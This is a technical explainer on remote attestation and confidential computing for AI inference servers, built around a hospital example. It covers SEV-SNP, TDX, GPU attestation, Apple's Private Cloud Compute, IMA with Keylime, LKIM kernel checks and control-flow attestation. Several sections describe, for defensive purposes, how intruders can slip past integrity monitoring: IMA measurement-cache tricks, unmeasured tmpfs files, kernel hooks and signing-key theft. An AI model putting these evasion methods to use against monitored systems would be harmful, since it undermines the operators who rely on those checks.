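| No remote shell | Changes by administrators or by anyone with their passwords | Attacks through the requests the server must accept |
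| Frequent restarts | Malware that exists only in memory | The flaw that let the malware in, and malware in firmware |

The intruder from the 30-day example, who entered through a kernel flaw on day 3, could get past the first three restrictions. The kernel performs the disk check and often the signature check, so an intruder who controls it can switch them off. A daily restart would remove the intruder within 24 hours instead of leaving 27 days to copy records. But the clean image still has the flaw, and an attacker who can resend the malicious request could be back within minutes. Restarts help most when the first attack was difficult to repeat, or when the vendor has fixed the flaw in the meantime.

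The hospital also needs evidence that the restarts happen. A TPM quote includes a reset counter, so a verifier can check that it has increased.

### Virtual machines that the host cannot read

So far we have assumed that nothing below the operating system interferes with it. But on an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read and rewrite everything in a virtual machine's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX prevent this by protecting the whole virtual machine in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

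*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design that treats the hypervisor as an attacker. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from putting back an old copy of a page or swapping two pages, so the hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and where it belongs. The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine and observe timing.

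#### What SEV-SNP measures

A separate security processor on the AMD chip measures the virtual machine as the hypervisor loads it, one page at a time. In simplified form, each page updates the launch measurement $D$ like this:

$$D_{i+1} = H(D_i \,\|\, H(\text{page}_i) \,\|\, \text{address}_i \,\|\, \text{type}_i \,\|\, \text{permissions}_i)$$

This resembles the TPM's extend rule, with $H$ standing for SHA-384. Loading the same pages at different addresses or in a different order gives a different result.

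In a typical direct launch, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initrd, the kernel's startup options and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover disks that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. Including a dm-verity root hash in the startup options fills much of this gap, because the measurement then also covers the contents of the disk.

When the virtual machine asks for a report, the security processor signs the launch measurement and 64 bytes that the machine supplies, such as a nonce or a hash of a public key. The report also includes the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip (which some cloud providers hide), and a policy that covers whether debugging is allowed. A verifier who checks only the signature and the measurement could accept a machine whose host can read its memory through a debugging feature.

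The launch measurement stays the same while the virtual machine runs, but some other fields in the report describe the current state. The newest report format, for example, lists which protections against known hardware flaws were active at launch and which are active now. A fresh report can therefore reveal a change in the platform, but Asad and colleagues say it can't show whether somebody has compromised the virtual machine since launch.

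The owner can also sign the expected measurement in advance. The security processor then cancels the launch if the image doesn't match, so an altered image never runs under the owner's authorisation.

#### What TDX adds

SEV-SNP reports a single measurement, whereas TDX has one fixed register and four runtime registers, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software. The fixed register, MRTD, normally covers the virtual firmware. That firmware and the software after it record later stages in the runtime registers (RTMRs), which are extended the same way as PCRs.

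A verifier who checks only MRTD therefore knows which virtual firmware started but not which kernel. With Intel's attestation service, the verifier can cover the kernel either by relying on the virtual firmware to enforce secure boot or by comparing the kernel's hash in the event log with a reference value.

Producing a TDX quote takes two steps. *PAL*M* (2026) explains that the processor first makes a local report of the measurements and protects it with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Only the same processor can check that code, so a hospital cannot verify the local report. Intel's quoting enclave then turns the report into a signed quote that anyone can verify with Intel's certificates. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Intel's certificates confirm that the platform is genuine, but customers must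 judge the contents themselves.

The runtime registers are useful for planned changes. If the operator installs a new inference program on day 10, the virtual machine can extend a register with the program's hash, and the next quote will reflect the change. Since version 6.16, Linux has presented the registers as files, and writing to a file extends its register, according to Linux kernel documentation. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a kernel change that lets IMA record its file hashes in one of these registers, without a TPM.

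| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at launch | One measurement, which can include the kernel | MRTD, normally the virtual firmware |
| Later measurements | None in the report | Four runtime registers |
| Signer | Security processor on the chip | Quoting enclave on the same machine |
| Space for the customer's data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of TDX machines owned by many different operators. A machine gets its disk key only if its registers match those of an unmodified boot, and it must attest again about every 72 minutes. Because the runtime registers, like PCRs, change only when software extends them, repeated attestation would miss an intruder who altered only the kernel's memory. The operators also have physical access to the machines and might extract the machines'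 signing keys.

### A virtual TPM that the guest cannot alter

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, but a virtual TPM (vTPM) can supply them. Running the vTPM inside the protected virtual machine protects it from the host, but if the guest kernel runs the vTPM, an intruder who took over that kernel could still tamper with it.

AMD's solution is to divide the virtual machine into four privilege levels, which the processor enforces. A small program called the SVSM runs at level 0, the most privileged, and contains the vTPM. The customer's Linux system runs at level 2 and cannot read or write the SVSM's memory, even from its kernel. The verifier connects the vTPM to the hardware as follows:

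1. The security processor includes the SVSM in the launch measurement.
2. The SVSM requests a report and puts a hash of the vTPM's public key in the 64 free bytes.
3. The verifier checks the launch measurement and confirms that the request came from level 0.
4. The verifier accepts quotes signed with that vTPM's key.

Verifiers can easily overlook the level check. An intruder who controls Linux at level 2 can also request a genuine report with the right launch measurement and put a fake vTPM's key in it. The report gives the requester's level as 2, so a verifier that checks the level rejects it. The intruder can't request a report as level 0, because the SVSM erases the key for the level 0 channel from the memory that Linux can read.

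Thomas and colleagues are more sceptical about combining SEV-SNP with a TPM. They argue that a customer who distrusts the host can't rely on it to pass commands to a physical TPM, and they doubt that SEV-SNP has a way to keep secrets safely from one launch to the next, so they treat each launch as a new machine whose keys need fresh certification. A vTPM in the SVSM avoids the first problem but not necessarily the second. The second may not matter much for an inference server that restarts from a clean image, since it shouldn't need to keep any data between launches.

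### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor's memory is not enough. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this feature works with TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connection to the protected virtual machine. The verifier checks a TDX quote and a separate report from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

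The GPU's report establishes the GPU's identity and condition. The virtual machine controls which model and calculations the GPU receives, so an intruder in the virtual machine can misuse a genuine GPU.

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its NVLink traffic, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. At the time, no cloud provider offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode.

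*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes the situation nine months later. On Hopper, Protected PCIe gives one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. On Blackwell's B300, the host can divide the group into sets of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers, who share the switches between them. Each customer can check the GPUs' confidential mode and the apparent health of the connections, but the evidence doesn't yet cover the host software that manages the switches, its settings, or the routes it has programmed. Encryption should stop a wrongly routed message from being readable, but the hospital has to trust that the network is arranged correctly.

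Buyers should check NVIDIA's current documents for their exact GPU and software version, because advice written for the H100 can be wrong for the B300. NVIDIA's design is also hard for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct how the system fits together before analysing its security.

Trask and colleagues used this hardware for an evaluation with two relying parties. Google wanted to protect the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and outside evaluators wanted to keep their test questions secret from Google. The test ran in a protected machine with an H100, and each side could check the attestation before sending anything. The framework also lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The framework therefore limits what approved software can do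 with the data, as well as which software runs.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, combines most of these restrictions. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, its servers run a reduced operating system based on iOS and macOS, with no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging mechanism. Only log entries of kinds that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the server, so an administrator can't switch on detailed logging during an outage.

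In each server, the Secure Enclave loads the list of permitted code, which nobody can extend while the server runs, and protects the keys that decrypt users' requests. It also generates new random encryption keys for the data disk at every restart and never saves them, so anything the server wrote to that disk before the restart becomes unreadable.

Before a phone sends a request, it goes through these steps:

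1. The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address, and the request for servers doesn't identify the user.
2. Apple's load balancer offers a small group of servers.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate, which rests on a key in that server's Secure Enclave.
4. The phone checks that each server's measurements match a software release in a public log.
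5. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can read it.

Hiding the user's identity makes it harder for an attacker to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers also limits how many requests any one compromised server can read.

#### What the transparency log adds

The log in step 4 is a transparency log, a public list that Apple can add entries to but can't remove them from without detection. It addresses cases where a government forces a provider to deploy a compromised build. Apple could sign such a build, but phones wouldn't use it until its measurements appeared in the log, which would leave a permanent public record of the build.

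Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can compare them with the log. It provides a virtual environment for testing the software on a Mac, and it releases the source code of some security-critical parts. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that this code includes the part that creates and checks attestations.

The log doesn't prevent the use of bad software. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A harmful build could handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it, and researchers would still have to find the fault. The log strongly deters deliberate tampering but does much less about honest mistakes.

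Inspecting software images also cannot detect hardware tampering. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Users have to rely on Apple and its auditors for these hardware checks.

#### PCC outside Apple's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's cloud, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the design doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. Apple also applies its rules on publication and administrator access to the host's software, even though TDX is supposed to prevent the host from doing harm. Attestation of components that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A public ledger of software images would not reveal a substituted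 server, so Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the fleet. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

PCC has also become more complicated. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, shows that Apple's updated security guide covers settings that can change while a server runs and an agent that keeps limited information between requests. Neither is necessarily unsafe, but a reviewer now has to examine which settings Apple can change and what the agent keeps. Google's rival service has gone further. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces memory that persists on the server, so Google can't rely on a restart to protect that information.

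### When a restricted start is enough

Encrypted memory doesn't stop an attack that arrives in a legitimate request, which is why Thomas and colleagues consider Linux in a TDX or SEV virtual machine no safer from malicious data and rootkits than Linux outside one. If an attacker uses a malformed scan to exploit a bug in the hospital's image decoder, and then exploits a kernel flaw, the processor will still encrypt the attacker's memory. The attacker may even be harder to find, because the cloud company's security tools can't look inside the virtual machine from the host.

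Good design can limit the damage from an attack. PCC's servers in Google's cloud first read network data in a separate process, and they frequently replace the software that different requests share. Thomas and colleagues use short-lived processes so that a malicious message affects only the process that handles it. These measures work as long as the kernel keeps the processes isolated from each other.

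Many attestation designs assume that the system's protections keep working at run time. *PRA-TLS* (2026), for example, assumes that an attacker can't modify the Linux kernel after boot and that SELinux keeps enforcing its policy.

A restricted start is probably enough for a small virtual machine that accepts short text requests from one customer, has no route to anyone else, and restarts every day, because an attacker would have few ways in and little time before the next restart.

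The hospital's actual server is a harder case because it has to decode complicated medical images, some from other clinics, and may run general-purpose Linux for months. Moving the decoder to a separate virtual machine would help, but the hospital still needs evidence from after boot if the main server needs frequent software changes or has to run scripts. *Full Trust Alchemist* argues that existing attestation for confidential virtual machines doesn't capture enough of this later state, and proposes collecting it through hooks in the guest's own kernel. An intruder who controls that kernel could interfere with the collection, so the hospital would also need a way to check the kernel itself.

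## Measuring files and the kernel while the system runs

If a server loads new software after it starts, measurement has to continue while it runs. Linux can hash files as programs use them, and other tools can check the running kernel for tampering.

### How IMA measures a file

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues Linux's boot measurements into normal operation. Suppose the operator of the hospital's server installs a new image decoder on day 10 and runs it. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, from the IMA documentation, the kernel then does the following:

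1. It looks for a matching rule in the IMA policy. A typical rule covers every program about to run.
2. If a rule matches, it hashes the decoder's file.
3. It adds an entry with the hash and the file's name to the IMA log, and extends PCR 10 with a hash of that entry.
4. If the policy also requires appraisal, it compares the file with a signature or hash stored alongside it, and refuses to run the decoder if they don't match.

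The log's first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which links the log to the boot. PCR 10 covers the file names as well as the hashes, so an intruder can't relabel an entry as they could in the firmware's log.

Measurement, like measured boot, blocks nothing and is useful only if a verifier reads the result. Appraisal works like secure boot and needs neither a TPM nor a verifier. A stored hash is weak protection against an attacker who can restart the machine into their own system, because they can change a file and store a new hash for it. Thomas and colleagues therefore use signatures, which an attacker can't forge without the private key.

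The policy determines how much IMA covers. Linux's built-in "tcb" policy measures programs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware loaded by the kernel, and every file the administrator account reads. *IMA Policy*, also from the IMA documentation, advises against measuring everything. A log record can take 300 bytes, so a server's log would take 1.5 MB if it had 5,000 records after boot and 30 MB if it reached 100,000. A database that changes constantly could add millions more records, each requiring a slow TPM operation. These records wouldn't help the verifier, because nobody can predict the hash of a healthy database.

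IMA also records a violation if one program has a measured file open for writing while another has it open for reading. The program reading it may then get different contents from those IMA hashed.

### How Keylime checks the log

In Keylime, a program called the agent collects the evidence on the server and sends it to a verifier on another machine. The exchange is the same as for a boot log, except that the quote covers PCR 10 and is sent with the IMA log. According to *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, from Keylime's documentation, the verifier compares the log entries with an allowlist of file paths and approved hashes. If it finds an unknown file or a wrong hash, it marks the server as failed and stops polling it.

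The verifier doesn't have to replay the whole log each time. If it last confirmed a value of 585 in the toy register and receives one new entry of 12, it computes 31 × 585 + 12, takes the remainder after division by 1009, and expects 994. Files may load after the TPM signs the quote but before the agent reads the log, so the log can contain entries that the quote doesn't cover. *IMA Event Log*, from the IMA documentation, therefore tells verifiers to replay entries until they match the quote and not to treat any later entries as a failure.

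In an example from Keylime's documentation, an administrator runs a script named evil_script.sh that isn't on the allowlist. The verifier accepts 781 entries, rejects the script and marks the machine as failed. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) timed a similar test. Keylime detected the script in under a second, and the other servers took about three seconds to cut off their encrypted connections to the affected one.

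Keylime is mature enough that SUSE (2025) documents it for a commercial version of Linux. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) also ran it inside a confidential virtual machine, using a vTPM in AMD's SVSM. Keylime's protocols needed no changes apart from the list of TPM manufacturers it accepts. But Keylime has no built-in support for checking the processor's own report, so tying the vTPM to the hardware requires an added step.

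Some operators update the kernel with kexec, which starts a new kernel without restarting the hardware. PCR 10 then keeps its old value, so the verifier needs the logs from before and after the change. The old kernel has to pass its log to the new one, and it copies the log slightly before it hands over control. If IMA measures a file in that interval, the entry is lost, and a healthy server may fail its next check.

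### What the file log misses

IMA misses changes made only in memory, including code that a program generates there. *Attestation Security*, from Keylime's documentation, adds that IMA's log can't guarantee a file's current state, even on disk.

The TPM also doesn't check who is extending PCR 10. Any program with access to the TPM can add its own entry, and the verifier can't distinguish it from one that IMA made. This doesn't help an intruder hide a program that IMA has already recorded, because nobody can remove an entry. But it means the log is much better evidence that no unapproved file was loaded than that a particular approved file was. For example, an entry for the agreed AI model doesn't prove that a hospital's server loaded it.

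#### Files that the policy skips

Keylime's sample policy and Linux's built-in policy both ignore files in tmpfs, a file system that exists only in memory, so an intruder could save a program there and run it without creating an entry. The sample policy also ignores the file system normally used by containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Operators often run AI software in containers, so the sample policy could record most of the hospital's server but omit the inference program.

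Measuring containers on a shared server creates a privacy problem, because the log lists every customer's files. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) proposes attesting each container separately, so that a customer sees only the measurements of its own container and that container's dependencies.

#### Files that IMA has already seen

After IMA records a file, it normally doesn't record it again unless the file changes. In February 2025, Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told the mailing list for Linux integrity features about two ways to exploit this.

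Suppose Keylime's allowlist excludes a directory for temporary files. When an intruder runs a malicious program there, IMA records it, but Keylime ignores the entry. The intruder then moves the program to a directory that Keylime does check, on the same file system, and runs it again. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no entry, so Keylime doesn't detect it.

Wang's other case concerns updates. A server runs a vulnerable program, and IMA logs the program's hash. The operator later installs a fixed version and removes the old hash from the allowlist. If an intruder then runs the old version again, IMA adds no entry, so a verifier that reads only new entries does not detect it. A restart clears both problems because IMA starts a new log.

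#### Scripts

Wang also found that a policy for executables misses a script only if someone passes the script's name to the interpreter. If they run the script directly, IMA measures it as a program. Since version 6.14, Linux has let an interpreter check a script with the kernel before running it, and IMA can measure the script then. This works only with interpreters whose developers have added the check.

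#### Keeping the allowlist current

If the server installs an update before the allowlist includes it, the update looks like an attack. According to *PRA-TLS*, Ruffin and colleagues showed in experiments with Keylime that unexpected operating system updates cause false alarms. They also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA. Generating the allowlist automatically as updates arrive reduces these problems, but the hospital then has to trust the system that generates it.

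Keylime supplies scripts that build an allowlist from a running machine, though its documentation recommends them only as a starting point. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) still lists writing policies and handling updates among the gaps in real deployments.

The verifier can check signatures instead of hashes, so that a vendor's update passes without a new allowlist. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes a software repository that adapts packages for this purpose. It could handle 99.76% of the packages in the main and community collections of Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution. Checking signatures is weaker because, according to Keylime's documentation, it doesn't detect a renamed file or an old version that has replaced a new one. For example, if somebody renames `mv`,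 the program that moves files, to `rm`, the name of the program that deletes them, its signature is still valid.

### Checking the live kernel

The intruder in the 30-day example controls the kernel, so they can switch IMA off or make it record approved hashes. To detect this, something has to examine the kernel's memory again after boot. Spina and colleagues list four kinds of evidence:

| Part of the kernel | What the check compares | What it can reveal |
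| --- | --- | --- |
| System-call table, which holds the addresses of the functions that handle programs' requests | A hash of the table with one taken at boot | Requests diverted to an intruder's code |
| Interrupt table, which holds the addresses of the code that responds to hardware signals and processor errors | A hash of the table with one taken at boot | Interrupts diverted to an intruder's code |
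| Module list, which names the add-on code in the kernel | The list with an allowlist | An unauthorised module |
| Deeper invariants, which are relationships that should always hold between the kernel's data structures | The structures with the expected relationships | Rootkits that hide by editing the kernel's data |

Linux normally loads its kernel at a different random address at each start, which changes the addresses in the two tables. Vendors therefore can't publish a single correct hash for each table, so the check takes its reference hashes from the machine. If an intruder alters a table before the check takes its reference, the check will accept the altered table as correct.

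The deeper checks are necessary because a rootkit can delete its own name from the module list. A check could still find the rootkit by looking for function addresses that point to code outside the kernel and outside every listed module. Like the run-time properties that Kil proposed for ordinary programs, these rules hold however the data changes. They are easier to justify for the kernel because one set can serve every machine that runs that kernel.

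The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) checks the kernel's code, its function addresses and many of these relationships. Thomas and colleagues explain that it can catch an intruder who entered through an unknown flaw because, whatever the flaw, the intruder has to make a lasting change to keep control, and there are relatively few places to make one. The day 3 intruder needs such a change to copy every new patient record. An intruder who wants only one encryption key could enter, copy it and restore the kernel before LKIM next checks it.

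#### Hooks that leave the tables alone

Linux has built-in debugging tools, such as kprobes, ftrace and tracepoints, that let an administrator attach code to functions in the running kernel. An intruder can use them to redirect those functions. Spina and colleagues warn that an intruder can do this without changing the system-call table, the interrupt table or the module list, so basic checks of these structures still pass.

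The remedy is to list every active hook and compare the list with the expected hooks. The expected list may be short on a production server, but not necessarily empty, because monitoring software uses the same tools. The MITRE framework requires vendors to disclose when a product doesn't list hooks. Buyers should still ask, because a vendor that advertises "kernel integrity monitoring" may check only the two tables and the module list.

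### A message filter built for attestation

Thomas and colleagues combined boot measurement, IMA and LKIM in a working system that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. The first program receives a message, the second rewrites its headers, the third decides whether it may leave, and the fourth sends it. No message may skip a step, and the rewriting and filtering programs must use approved configuration files. The hospital's inference server has a similar structure if it receives a scan, decodes it, runs the model and returns an answer.

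#### The adversary

The researchers assume a strong attacker. This attacker can log in as the administrator, change many of the files, restart the machine into any state, send it malicious messages, and take over the running kernel. The attacker can also repair the kernel quickly to hide the intrusion. There are three limits:

- The attacker can't alter the hardware or the firmware that starts the boot.
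- The attacker can't wait for an attestation to begin and then corrupt the kernel before it ends. The researchers assume that corrupting a kernel takes longer than repairing one.
- The attacker hasn't designed a rootkit specifically to deceive LKIM or misuse this system's signing key. The paper calls an attacker who has done so "attestation-attuned".

#### Five maxims

The researchers drew five rules, which they call maxims, from building the system:

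1. Restrict interactions so that the property you attest depends on a few parts that you can measure. SELinux lets each of the four programs read only from the step before it and write only to the step after it, apart from a place for logs and errors.
2. Re-measure programs that run for a long time and handle untrusted input, or replace them with short-lived ones. The system handles each message in new processes, but the kernel has to keep running, so LKIM re-measures it.
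3. Don't let attestation depend on a secret that a brief intrusion could reveal. The signing key therefore stays inside the TPM.
4. Make the evidence show that genuine attestation software produced it after an approved boot. The TPM uses the signing key only if PCRs 4, 7, 8, 9 and 11 hold the right values, which cover the kernel and the policies for SELinux and IMA.
5. Measure each layer before the layers that depend on it, and avoid circular dependencies.

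The second maxim is probably the most useful to the hospital. Starting a new image decoder for each scan avoids having to write rules specific to that decoder for checking its memory over a long run. This approach wouldn't work as well for the model, since reloading a large model for every request would be very slow.

#### Why the order of measurements matters

Suppose an attacker controls the kernel and wants the filter to use a bad configuration file. If the attestation software hashes the file before it checks the kernel, the attacker can leave the good file in place for the hash, swap in the bad one, and repair the kernel before LKIM measures it. Both measurements then pass even though the bad file is still in place.

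If LKIM runs first, it finds the corrupted kernel. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to repair the kernel before the check and corrupt it again before the software hashes the file. In the researchers' tests, a complete attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM took 5.05, leaving 0.43 seconds for everything else. But LKIM examines the kernel gradually, so a very fast attacker might alter a part it had already examined. The researchers exclude such an attacker and acknowledge that the ordering would be pointless against one.

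#### The tests and the overhead

The researchers attacked each layer of the system in turn:

| Attack | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Change a component measured at boot | The TPM refused to release the signing key |
| Load a malicious kernel module | The next LKIM check revealed it |
| Replace the SELinux policy while the kernel was corrupted | A measurement of the policy revealed it |
| Replace one of the message programs | Attestation revealed the change, and IMA can stop the altered program from starting |
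| Replace the attestation programs | IMA prevented it |
| Use a corrupted kernel to disable IMA | It worked, and would let an attacker replace LKIM with a program that always reports success |

They didn't try replaying old evidence or forging a signature, and rely on the protocol's design to prevent both.

The kernel test was not very demanding. The researchers used a ready-made module that hijacks the system call for stopping processes, a change that even a simple check of the system-call table should catch. Invary, the company with the exclusive licence to LKIM, published the module to test its own product. Invary also co-wrote the MITRE framework, which lists one of the researchers, Perry Alexander, as an Invary contributor. The results may still be right, but an independent test with hooks and unfamiliar rootkits would be more informative.

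Attestation slowed the system only slightly. With a check every 15 seconds, the filter handled 82,956 requests in ten minutes, 1.3% fewer than the 84,060 it handled without attestation. The largest slowdown in the other benchmarks was about 4%, for creating new processes. The test machine used a TPM emulated in software, so these figures do not include the delay of a real chip.

The researchers also used a program that searches for every sequence of corruptions and repairs that would escape detection. It found no successful attacks when they applied all the limits on the adversary, but it did find some when they relaxed any one of those limits.

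#### Two shortcomings

The researchers had to break two of their own maxims. LKIM depends on the kernel it checks, because it gets its information through eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. IMA, which is also part of the kernel, ensures that the LKIM program is genuine, creating the kind of circular dependency that the fifth maxim forbids. A rootkit designed with LKIM in mind could feed it false data.

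The other shortcoming is that the TPM can check that the boot was correct but can't identify which program is requesting a signature. TPM commands can carry a label for their source, called a locality, but Linux has no standard way to attach the labels that would identify one program. Instead, the system gives its signing program an encrypted copy of the signing key that no other program can read, and the TPM signs only for a program that presents this copy. An attacker who controls the kernel for a moment can take the copy, make future LKIM checks pass, and have the TPM sign false evidence. The third maxim was supposed to prevent this. The researchers recommend adding support for these labels to Linux and SELinux.

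They exclude rootkits tailored to LKIM because they consider them too difficult to build. That is reasonable while LKIM is little used, but less so as it spreads, since attackers can obtain a commercial product and study it. For now, LKIM would probably shorten an ordinary kernel intrusion from 27 days to the interval between checks, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it against a government's hackers.

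### Where to put the measuring code

The obvious way to avoid this circularity is to move the measuring code somewhere the kernel can't reach. Earlier versions of LKIM ran in one virtual machine on the Xen hypervisor and had read-only access to the memory of another, which ran the kernel under inspection. A rootkit could no longer falsify what LKIM read. Thomas and colleagues say the developers moved to eBPF because people now rarely run Linux on Xen and often use no hypervisor.

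| Location of the measuring code | How it reads the kernel | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In an ordinary program on the same system, as with LKIM today | By asking the kernel, through eBPF | A rootkit can falsify the answers |
| In another virtual machine or at a protected privilege level | Directly from memory | Depends on the hypervisor or the code that manages the levels |
| On a separate processor, such as one on a plug-in card | Directly from memory, over the computer's internal connections | Can't see the main processor's internal registers |

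A monitor on a separate processor is the most isolated because it shares no software with the server. But the main processor's registers determine which memory that processor uses. An intruder could leave a clean copy of a table where the monitor expects it and direct the main processor to an altered copy elsewhere.

Confidential computing makes outside inspection harder still. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory to keep the host out, so a monitor on the host or on an ordinary plug-in card can't read the kernel. The measuring code therefore has to run inside the protected virtual machine, in a part that the kernel can't alter.

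#### Using AMD's privilege levels

Thomas and colleagues sketch how to do this with SEV-SNP's four privilege levels, though they haven't built it:

- Level 0, the most privileged, contains the code that allocates memory and controls access to it.
- Level 1 contains a key manager, which could be a vTPM.
- Level 2 runs the Linux kernel.
- Level 3 runs LKIM, which can read the kernel's memory but not change it.

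This would fix both shortcomings. The kernel could no longer falsify what LKIM reads, and SELinux could control which programs send commands to the key manager.

The design gives LKIM fewer privileges than the kernel it inspects, so a bug in LKIM couldn't damage the kernel. But it depends on level 0 to keep the kernel out of LKIM's memory, partly by controlling page tables that Linux ordinarily manages itself. This memory protection is the part of the design that most needs a working prototype.

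The MITRE framework also allows the code that evaluates the evidence to run at level 0, where the kernel can't reach it. Only the signed verdict then leaves the virtual machine, which keeps the details of the kernel's memory private and avoids sending potentially gigabytes of data at every check. But a flaw in this code would expose everything in the virtual machine, including the vTPM's keys.

### Measuring the trusted environment itself

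Arm processors have long offered a protected place for such a monitor. TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which runs Linux or Android, and a secure world for sensitive services such as storing keys. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) describes several monitors that watch the normal world from the secure one, including one in Samsung's phones that periodically checks the Android kernel. But the secure world has its own kernel and applications, and attackers have found flaws in them. If an attacker takes over the secure world, its reports about the normal world can no longer be trusted.

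PDRIMA applies the methods of IMA to the secure world. Mao and Chang built it into OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. It works at four points:

1. When the device starts, PDRIMA hashes the secure kernel's code and important tables.
2. When an application loads, PDRIMA hashes it before it runs. It can refuse an application whose hash is wrong or whose version is too old.
3. While applications run, PDRIMA intercepts selected calls, such as requests from one application to another, and records their inputs and results.
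4. If a set time has passed since the last check, it hashes the unchanging parts of the kernel and applications again. If they have changed, it blocks the intercepted call or raises an alert.

The records go into a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and four software registers summarise the log. To attest, PDRIMA signs the log and registers together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier sends this evidence to a third party, which holds the reference values and makes the decision. The minimum version number fixes a weakness in IMA's signature checks, which accept old versions. Changing the policy requires a new, signed kernel image, which prevents an intruder from loosening it but also keeps the operator from adjusting it quickly.

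Mao and Chang tested PDRIMA on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. It increased the secure world's start-up time from 285 to 376 milliseconds, or 32%. Loading a 51 KB application took 63 milliseconds without PDRIMA, 80 with measurement, and 88 with both measurement and appraisal. Across four application sizes, measurement added about 22–28% to the loading time, and measurement with appraisal added about 35–40%. For most applications, this overhead occurs only once. The paper doesn't report the overhead of repeated hashing, which would matter more on a device that runs for months.

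PDRIMA has a circularity problem similar to LKIM's because it runs inside the kernel it measures. Its signing key is part of the same software image, so an intruder who took over the secure kernel could probably stop the checks and sign false evidence. The repeated hashes don't cover changing data, and Mao and Chang exclude attacks that exploit the time between checking something and using it. PDRIMA is therefore most convincing as a way to detect an altered or outdated application in the secure world.

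## Proving which instructions were executed

File hashes from IMA and kernel checks from LKIM show what code is in memory, but not the order in which the processor ran it. An intruder can do a lot of damage by running approved code in the wrong order. Control-flow attestation records that order and signs the record.

Proving which instructions were executed could also narrow the use gap. For example, an approved program may have an option to save a copy of each scan. Turning it on doesn't change the program's hash, but the instructions that save the copy run only when the option is on, so they would appear in a complete record of execution. So far, researchers have built such systems mainly for small devices.

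### How approved code runs in the wrong order

An attacker who finds a memory bug can overwrite the saved address where a program should resume after a function call, so that the processor continues from an address the attacker chose. In return-oriented programming, the attacker chains many short pieces of approved code, each ending with a return to a saved address. Jump-oriented programming instead uses pieces that end with jumps or calls whose destinations the program reads from memory.

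A control-flow graph shows which jumps a program's design allows. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor normally executes from start to finish, and each edge is a permitted move from one block to another. The attacks just described make the program follow an edge that isn't in the graph.

One defence, control-flow integrity, checks jumps on the machine itself and stops the program at a forbidden one. Some processors have features for this, such as Intel's CET. Control-flow attestation instead sends evidence to a remote verifier. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, compare control-flow integrity to secure boot and control-flow attestation to boot-time attestation. A remote customer can't see either secure boot or control-flow integrity working.

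### A program with five blocks

Suppose the hospital's server runs this small program for each request:

| Block | What it does | Next block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks whether the requester may see the patient's name | 2 if yes, 3 if no |
| 2 | Loads the full record | 4 |
| 3 | Loads the record without the name | 4 |
| 4 | Processes one slice of the scan | 4 again, or 5 after the last slice |
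| 5 | Sends the result | None |

The graph has six edges. If an authorised requester sends a scan with three slices, the log should read 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5. Real systems log memory addresses instead of block numbers.

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation and compressed this log with a hash chain, much as a PCR compresses boot measurements:

$$H_i = H(H_{i-1}, N_i)$$

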